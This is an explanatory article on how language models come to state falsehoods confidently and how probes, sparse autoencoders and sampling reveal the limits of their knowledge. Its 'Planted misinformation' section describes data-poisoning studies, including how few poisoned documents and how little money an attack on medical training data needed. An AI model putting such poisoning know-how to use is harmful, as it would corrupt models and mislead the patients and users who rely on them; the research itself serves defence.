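Researchers can rarely trace a model's error to its origin, but they have a fairly good account of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique and means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested this origin after finding a 1959 article with the words directly opposite each other, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

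The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Both papers predate GPT-3, so the phrase cannot have come from that model.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, two earlier models, did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently. The phrase also appeared in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were in wide use when the article was published. They think the most likely source is CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. The test is limited because a model that completes a snippet with the phrase may only be reproducing a badly scanned page, and might not recommend the technique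 to someone who asked how to examine a cell.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended its use in one of them as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Papers like these can enter the training data of later models and make them more likely to repeat the phrase.

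### Planted misinformation

The phrase spread by accident, but people can also plant false text on purpose. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce harmful models. In one experiment, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

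The effect of a 0.001% dose depends on its share of the text on the topic. If the dataset had contained 10 million tokens of genuine text about vaccines, the planted articles would have made up about 9% of the training text on the subject. An attacker who chose a rarer topic would need even less. As Krestnikov notes, Souly and colleagues later reported that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across models. That result suggests that a larger training set may not reduce the danger, but it does not replicate the medical findings.

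The only text about an invented topic is the text that was planted. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that chatbots including ChatGPT could suggest it to people who described sore, itchy eyes. The chatbots may have learned about the condition in training or found it through a live web search, and their answers alone do not show which.

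### Outdated statements

A model can repeat a statement that was true when it was written but has since become false. Suppose a company had the same chief executive for ten years, and 5,000 articles in the training data name her in that role. Another 100 name her successor, who took over two months before the data were collected. If the model follows these frequencies, it will name the former executive 98% of the time, even though every article was accurate when written. The right answer is in its training data, unlike the answer to a question about an event after the data end. *Truthful AI* described a similar weakness in GPT-3, which could give answers that were true in a context common in its training text but false in the current one.

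Estimates of how quickly information becomes outdated depend on the kind of information counted. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists "temporal decay" among the causes of hallucination and gives a figure of more than 50% staleness after six months. That figure can only describe fast-changing information, since capitals and birthdays hardly change.

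Pan and colleagues found that disagreements involving time were among the hardest in their test. When two accounts differed because something had changed, or because sources drew the boundaries of an event differently, models gave both accounts only 18% of the time on average. They gave both 39% of the time when the disagreement was about measurements or estimates. Reasoning step by step before answering helped more with disagreements involving time than with other kinds, but the average gain was only about 4 percentage points.

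### Sources that disagree

Pan and colleagues built their questions from web documents that a standard quality filter would have discarded. They used a language model to find pairs of documents that disagreed about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it. The models had no access to search and were instructed to give every value they recalled from reputable sources, and to say they did not know rather than guess.

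| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

When sources disagreed, the strongest models nearly always gave at least one of the two conflicting answers, but they gave both only about half the time. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both. One was how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, which some sources put at 78 and others at 80.

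An answer that gives only one account can still be correct. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised on the 27th, so a model that gives only the 26th as her date of birth is right. An answer that denies any disagreement is a larger problem for a reader. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B gave 5 August 1962 as the usual date of Marilyn Monroe's death and noted that some accounts say 4 August. With reasoning, it gave only the 5th and added that no reputable source reported a different date. Reasoning had the opposite effect on most of the larger models, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

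Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each account. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, models gave both accounts more often, by 15 percentage points. When support for the more common account was higher by the same amount, models failed outright less often but gave slightly fewer complete answers. These figures are correlations, and the corpus is only a stand-in for the undisclosed data behind most of these models. Still, the results are what one would expect if models learn an account only when it is repeated often enough.

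### Why a consistent falsehood leaves no doubt to report

The difference between a missing fact and a false one shows up in a model's probabilities. Take two people whose birthdays a model gets wrong. No passage in its training data gives Anna's birthday. A hundred passages give Boris's, but 95 of them copy the same mistake, 14 May, and only five have the right date. If the model follows the frequencies in its data and guesses evenly where it has none, the results are:

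| Person | Probability of the likeliest date | Chance that two attempts agree | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: no date in the data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Boris: 95 wrong dates, 5 right ones | 95% | 90.5% | 5% |

The model is more likely to be right about Boris than about Anna, but its wrong answer about him looks far more certain. Its probabilities for Anna signal uncertainty, which better training could turn into "I don't know". For Boris, they indicate only that a few sources disagree, and they would show no disagreement if all 100 passages had the wrong date.

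*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. This reference calls a wrong answer that a model repeats every time a "stable error". The paper used a sampling setting that makes likely answers even more likely. If the model in the example chose a date in a single step, that setting would raise the probability of 14 May from 95% to 99.7%, and all 15 samples would agree about 96% of the time.

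Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, tested the contrast by training models on facts about fictional entities, so that earlier learning could not interfere. They replaced some of the correct answers with wrong ones, either clustered on a few alternatives or spread over many. They counted a wrong answer as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in correct answers. As the share of wrong data grew, delusions increased faster when the wrong answers were clustered than when they were scattered, and at some scattered settings delusions declined. This supports the table, at least for models fine-tuned on facts they had never seen.

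### Other causes of high-certainty errors

Models can also give confident wrong answers without any wrong training data, and these delusions were common in some of Xu and colleagues' experiments. For each delusion, the training data contained an average of 27 other examples with a similar question and the same answer. The model had apparently carried over an answer that was correct for other entities, much as the popular "red" displaced the rarer "blue" in the shoe example.

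Models can also be certain and wrong about facts that they can recall. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then added a short introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases that the model got wrong. In 10 to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. The same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under two quite different introductions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

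The models in this experiment had already given the right answer, so it excludes falsehoods that a model had learned as its only answer. It shows that certainty can be misplaced for other reasons, but does not test the case of Boris. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), separates errors by whether the model has the right knowledge and by how certain it is. The models were highly certain in 9 to 43% of the errors they made despite having the knowledge. Memorised falsehoods belong in another group, where the model is certain but lacks the right answer. To check this sorting, the researchers altered the models' internal activity in a way that should help only if the knowledge was there. This corrected up to 22% of the errors classed as made despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others.

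Reasoning, too, can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, the chance is one half. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors overall, but the average chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems for the smaller model. Many of these problems require calculation, so a repeated wrong answer need not come from a false statement in the training data.

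Estimates of how common high-certainty errors are depend heavily on how researchers measure certainty. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the TriviaQA questions and classed 21% of its errors as high-certainty "delusions" when they used the probability of the answer, 32% when they used agreement between repeated answers, and 78% when they asked the model for its confidence. Qwen2.5-72B made fewer errors, but a higher share of them were delusions by the first two measures (23% and 42%). These are older models. The figures also combine every cause of certainty, so they do not show how many confident errors come from false training data.

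### Filtering and correcting the data

Removing falsehoods from the training data works well when the removal is complete. Krestnikov's larger models assigned at least 96% of the probability to the correct solution when they trained on the same kinds of problems without any false solutions. Removing only some of the false text helps less. In the experiments with mixed data, the model still favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false share was reduced from 80% to 60%.

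Real datasets are harder to clean because nobody has a list of the errors in them. Quality filters score documents on how closely they resemble good text, so they can pass a well-written article that repeats the popular story about Edison. A filter that removes statements at odds with the rest of the data could make matters worse, because in Boris's case it would delete the five copies of the correct date and keep the 95 copies of the wrong one. Krestnikov also warns that coordinated errors would escape filters that rely on errors being diverse.

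Even when developers know about an error, a simple filter can remove too much. Deleting every document that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. Snoswell and colleagues point this out about their own article. A model trained on the remaining text might never produce the phrase, but it would have no basis for correcting a user who used it.

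Quality filters also discard true but uncommon facts. All the questions in Pan and colleagues' test came from documents that such a filter had rejected, yet independent, authoritative sources supported each answer. The facts are therefore still available elsewhere on the web, but a filtered dataset contains fewer copies of them. Developers who filter out errors may also remove some rarely mentioned facts from the training data entirely, and may remove what little support a less common account had.

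A more targeted approach is to remove examples that interfere with a particular answer. When Xu and colleagues deleted training examples that closely resembled their models' delusions and retrained, accuracy rose from 93.2 to 96.2%, and the share of errors that were delusions fell from 9.9 to 3.8%. The deleted examples were not necessarily false. This method requires knowing which answers are wrong, which was easy for a small set of fictional facts but would be very hard for the whole web.

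Instead of changing the training data, developers can give the model better sources when it answers. Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each TriviaQA question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 69% to 88%, and its delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all questions. This method can correct an outdated answer about a company's chief executive as soon as a new article appears. It would do little to correct Boris's birthday if 19 of the 20 passages gave the wrong date of 14 May.

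## What a model represents internally about the limits of its knowledge

A base model can assign very different probabilities to real and invented history yet write about both in the same assured style. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities and the style separately. They trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century. Because the model had no post-training, any expressions of doubt in its output had to come from imitating its sources.

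### Perplexity and expressed doubt in base models

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. It equals e raised to the power of the average pretraining penalty per token. If the model gives every token in the passage a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30.

Chen and colleagues wrote three sets of 92 prompts. The first set described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as an emperor ordering Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented detail to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

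The real prompts appeared in full at most once in the training text, so the model had evidently learned which people and deeds go together. The result is weaker evidence that the model separated truth from fiction, because flying would be a surprising subject in an examination record even if the story were true. Real and invented events also overlap. Their averages are about one standard deviation apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.77 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

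To measure expressed doubt, the researchers had the model continue each question 30 to 50 times and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". The rate was 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Court etiquette seems to explain why the rate was higher for familiar questions. Officials in the old texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail, and the model reproduced the formula when a question resembled its sources. Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive because both rates are averages over seven snapshots from a single training run, which are not independent.

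They ran similar tests on seven older models that also had no post-training:

| Model | Perplexity of invented history relative to real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318M | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 (English), 124M | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2, 355M | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2, 774M | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.56B | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
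| rinna (Japanese), 110M | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna, 336M | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna, 1.3B | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Invented history was significantly less predictable than real history for six of the eight models, all except the two smallest Japanese ones. None of the eight expressed doubt significantly more often about unfamiliar questions. For example, the largest GPT-2 continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". The tests of doubt used only 30 questions in English and ten in Japanese, and counting keywords misses doubt phrased in other words, so they could have missed a modest effect.

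Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn to admit ignorance only through explicit training. Their largest model has 1.56 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot rule out that much larger base models behave differently. But the same kind of training text would still contain few admissions of ignorance for a larger model to imitate.

### Linear probes

Perplexity comes from a model's output probabilities, but researchers can also examine the calculations that produce those probabilities. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

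A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from these numbers. One way to build it is to ask the model many questions, record the hidden state at the end of each question, and sort the states by whether the model went on to answer correctly. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w. If μ is the midpoint between the averages, a new state h has the score:

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

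Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). For a question with the state (5, 2), subtracting the midpoint gives (2.5, 1), so the score is (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

Kadavath and colleagues brought this idea to wide attention in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict whether those models could answer a question. Their models were proprietary and they released no code, as Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues note in *No Answer Needed* (2025). The later paper repeats the test on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built each probe from TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects.

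For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic gold medals and 0.71 on people's birth years. It scored 0.84 on one-step sums but 0.50, which is chance, on mathematical word problems. This difference would make sense if the hidden state at the end of a question reflects whether the model can recall an answer directly, because a word problem takes several steps that the model has not yet started.

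Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. The questions that got this reply had lower scores than the ones the models got wrong, so the direction seems to track something like confidence. It also missed some errors. Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and this was among its highest-scoring wrong answers.

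Such simple probes work well. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared matched pairs of examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A standard linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.952, and twelve more complex designs did no better. When the researchers removed the single direction connecting the averages of the two groups, detection fell to chance. Matched pairs make the task easier than in ordinary use, so the 0.952 is better evidence of the signal's shape than of how many errors a probe would catch.

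### Features for known and unknown names

To build a probe, researchers must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction in the current state, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the number of non-zero strengths, so the network has to rebuild each state from a few of many thousands of directions. Researchers call these directions features and try to infer what each one represents from the text that activates it.

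Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known entities and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones. They then looked for features with a large difference for all four kinds of entity.

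Researchers found a known-entity feature that responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature that responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". To test whether the model uses these features, they added each feature's direction to the model's hidden states as it processed questions about 100 unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then made up facts about a non-existent player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's parameters cut refusals sharply.

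The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction that pretraining had already produced, which would explain why Chen and colleagues found the distinction even where it was not expressed in words. However, the added directions were about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

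### A default refusal and how it misfires

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers traced which features influenced one another as the model answered short questions. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks a question. Unless they are suppressed, these features lead the model to reply that it lacks the information.

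When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default refusal, and other features supply "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, nothing suppresses the refusal, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered fairly consistently that he plays chess.

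The same thing can happen without interference. Anthropic found that a name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model has learned little else about the person. For example, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused instead.

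This mechanism checks the name in a question, not the particular fact the user wants. It should work well for people whose names and details are both missing from the training data. It should work worst for moderately well-known people, whose names appear often but whose minor details hardly appear.

The account is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts. In one test, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, which does not fit the account.

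### Answering by default in a small Qwen model

Some models do not refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions: 143 were about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about matters after the data ended. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong.

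All 147 refusals were on questions from the last group, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On the older questions the model gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. It seems to have learned to refuse when a question looks recent, and to answer otherwise, whether or not it has the fact.

Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. Several features were associated with refusals, including one for the opening word "As", but none marked invented answers as a group. Kazei concludes that the model answers by default, and so invents an answer when the fact is missing. The search could have missed a marker, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states.

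Experiments that change the hidden state support the same interpretation. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its hidden state towards refusal just before the first word of the answer. With a push nearly as large as the state, 97% of the replies opened with a refusal phrase, but only 30% ended up as refusals because the model usually went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to open with a refusal phrase, without changing its hidden state, gave about the same result. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins and has little effect on whether the fact is available.

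Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, refusing 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default. This is plausible, but these models differ in many other ways, so a firm test would have to vary the post-training of a single base model.

### Whether probes read the question instead of the model's knowledge

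A probe can accurately predict a model's failures without detecting anything about what the model has learned. Nearly every post-cutoff question in Kazei's test contains a year, and a classifier given only the text can identify post-cutoff questions with about 95% accuracy. Since models usually fail on these questions, a probe could predict many failures by detecting the year.

To control for this, Kazei trained four classifiers that never see the hidden state. One uses the words of the question, and another uses numerical features of the text. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds whether the question is well known, obscure or post-cutoff. The probe gets credit only for the accuracy it adds to the best of these. The table gives that margin in percentage points:

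| Model | Refusal or invention, Kazei's questions | Right or not, PopQA | Right or not, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the hidden state helped to predict whether the model would refuse or invent an answer. In Llama, the gain of 2.2 points was within the noise. Llama refused almost every post-cutoff question it could not answer, so a probe of its hidden state could add little to the prediction.

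Predicting whether Qwen would be right was much harder than predicting whether it would refuse. On Kazei's own questions, the margin was 2.4 points overall, 3.0 on the older questions and −2.5 on the obscure ones, all within the noise. Kazei suggests this is because the model produces the refusal, so something in its hidden state must lead to it, while the correctness of an answer depends on the world, and the model need not represent it.

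Llama's results on PopQA and TriviaQA show that some models carry information about the limits of their knowledge. Refusals explain little of Llama's advantage, which was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA after Kazei removed them. Size is also an unlikely explanation, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei considers the most plausible cause to be a stage of Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly.

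Some of the answer key is unreliable. An automated check of the 400 post-cutoff questions that nobody had verified flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. These errors can make the grading of right and wrong answers less accurate, but they do not affect which replies count as refusals, so the 7.4 and 16.3 point figures are more reliable than the small correctness margins.

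Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger models. Their text-only classifiers used a numerical summary of each question, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the dataset both methods were trained on, the text-only classifiers beat the probes for five of the six models. On questions about cities, birth years and medals, the probes did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. The classifiers had probably learned which kinds of trivia a model gets wrong, which helped little on other datasets.

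*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on hidden states to identify what capability a question requires, which is a different property from the limits of a model's knowledge. On 220 questions with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only methods. This is further evidence that hidden states hold information beyond a question's surface wording.

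The objection therefore holds for many headline figures. A probe with 80% accuracy may get most of that accuracy from the question alone, as apparently happens when probes predict correctness in Qwen3-1.7B. But the objection does not explain the results for Llama, the transfer to new subjects, or the experiments in which changing a direction changed the model's behaviour.

### What hidden states add to the answer

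Probes applied to completed answers have a related problem, because the text of an answer may itself reveal the error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinated text from the hidden states of a separate model that had not written it, so the probes could not have used the internal states of the model that did. They reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on a question-answering test they had not seen in training. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes of the hidden states.

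The second paper also includes a task in which the wording gives no hint of the answer. An ant moves around a grid, and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. On short paths, a score from the model's own output reached 0.59 and a probe of its hidden states reached 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. So the hidden states contained some information that the output did not reflect, but only where the model could partly do the task.

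Whether a model's hidden states contain more knowledge of ordinary facts than its output shows seems to depend on how researchers read the output. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The study built each direction in the hidden states from 50 labelled questions. In all 36 combinations of model and test, the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the best method of reading the model's choice of letter. But it was more accurate in 34 of the 36 than a cruder method, which scores the wording of each option. A study that used only the cruder method could have concluded that the hidden states contained knowledge missing from the output.

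In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output gave small gains, raising AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 in two models.

Numerical facts may be an exception. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. A linear model trained on the hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics, especially less common ones, better than the language model's written answers did. The hidden states may encode a statistic's rough size, whereas a written answer has to give a particular number. A good estimate of a region's unemployment rate is useful, but it does not mean that the language model had stored the published figure.

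### Whether probes carry over to new questions

A probe is of limited use if it only works on questions like those it was trained on. Kazei tested whether probes carry over to other questions by training them on one dataset and applying them to another. In Llama 3.2 3B, the transferred probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Qwen and Gemma, the transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common outcome.

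Directions seem to transfer better when they are learned from varied questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from TriviaQA transferred best overall. Directions learned from narrow sets, such as the one on medals, mostly pointed in unrelated ways, which suggests that they had picked up peculiarities of each subject. The 70-billion-parameter model transferred well between more pairs of datasets than the smaller models did, but it was the only model of that size in the study, so this result only hints that transfer improves with scale.

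The results so far concern facts a model may not have learned, but probes can also detect when a prompt lacks the information needed to answer a question. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B passages paired with questions. In one unanswerable example, the passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic.

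The researchers computed many candidate directions by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at several positions in every layer. They added each direction to the model's state and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable", rather than the one that best separated the two kinds of question.

On questions from the same dataset, a conventional classifier trained on the hidden states detected about 87% of unanswerable questions, compared with about 83% for the direction. On datasets that neither method had seen, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. Adding the direction with enough strength made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. Some of the apparent mistakes came from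 wrong labels, which the researchers found in 26% of the failures they examined.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) had less success with a wider range of tests. Probes trained on SQuAD, a standard set of passages and questions, reached about 90% accuracy on it, and the best single autoencoder features reached about 80%. Both also worked well on equations with an undefined variable, such as n × t when the prompt gives values only for n and u. But the probe did badly when the prompt mentioned a person and asked their age, where the model had to recognise that it had learned about the actor Gerard Butler but not about "Tania Scott", an unfamiliar name.

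The undefined variable and the SQuAD questions both involve information missing from the prompt, whereas Tania Scott's age is missing from the training data. The probe's failure suggests that Gemma 2 represents these two gaps at least partly differently, so a detector for one may miss the other. A search using SQuAD missed autoencoder features in the model that handled the celebrity questions. Lavi and colleagues' directions may have transferred better partly because all four of their main datasets pair a question with a passage, although they report that the directions also worked on questions with no agreed answer.

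Poor transfer is therefore a serious limitation, but its severity varies with the model, the training questions and the kind of gap. A developer could reasonably use a probe on questions similar to those it was tested on. A probe for a general assistant would need testing on each kind of question, and its threshold might need adjusting, because Lavi and colleagues found that their direction still separated the two groups on new datasets but the best threshold moved.

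### Recall and truth

Errors are harder to detect with any of these signals when the training data contain a falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided hallucinations into those that draw on an association learned in training and those that do not. It found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. An error from a learned association therefore produces hidden states much like those of a correct answer. Boris's wrong birthday, 14 May, appeared in 95 of 100 passages, so a probe would probably register it as successful recall.

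Popular misconceptions may be easier to detect. When Armstrong and colleagues also tested their 12 models on TruthfulQA, the hidden-state direction outperformed the output in 11 of them, by as much as 41.3 points. A direction built from the answers alone, without the questions, was nearly as accurate and also distinguished true statements from false ones. These models apparently contained some information about the truth of an answer that their choices did not reflect. The direction had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models tested, where the output had improved enough to match it.

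The two findings are compatible if the training data include corrections for some falsehoods but not others. The web contains many articles correcting famous misconceptions, so a model can learn both the false belief and the fact that it is false. But when a mistake in an obscure person's birthday is copied, usually nobody has published a correction.

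## Detecting missing knowledge from a model's answers and stated confidence

Most users of a language model cannot inspect its hidden states, so they have to look for signs of missing knowledge in its answers. They can check the probabilities of the generated words, ask the same question several times and compare the replies, or ask the model how confident it is. None of these methods requires a trained probe or a list of correct answers.

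### The probability of the generated words

A model computes the probability of every token as it writes, so this signal costs almost nothing extra, but many developers do not give users access to it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the usual calculation. For a question x and an answer of N tokens, s₁ to s_N, it averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

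score = (1/N) × Σ ln P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

The average stops long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while two such tokens have a joint probability of 0.81, but both answers get the same score. Averaging can also hide a doubtful word. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives someone's birthday, and the model assigns 0.99 to nine of the tokens but only 0.1 to the month. The score corresponds to 0.79 per token, which looks fairly confident, although the sentence is probably false.

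A low score may also mean only that the model could have phrased the same answer differently, as with "Tokyo" and "It is Tokyo". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models on two sets of such questions, without step-by-step reasoning. The probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. When the models instead picked a confidence level from a ten-point scale, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65. The letter's probability may be less informative in reasoning models, because they have often chosen an answer during the reasoning, before they write the letter.

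*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models tend to reply in a few tokens and give each token a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. In one example, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters chose D on a question whose answer was B, with no measurable uncertainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. The single reply and the five samples almost certainly used different settings, since a letter with a probability above 0.999 would come up five times in a row in more than 99% of cases. Even so, the example suggests that repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that the probabilities in a single reply don't show.

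### Disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

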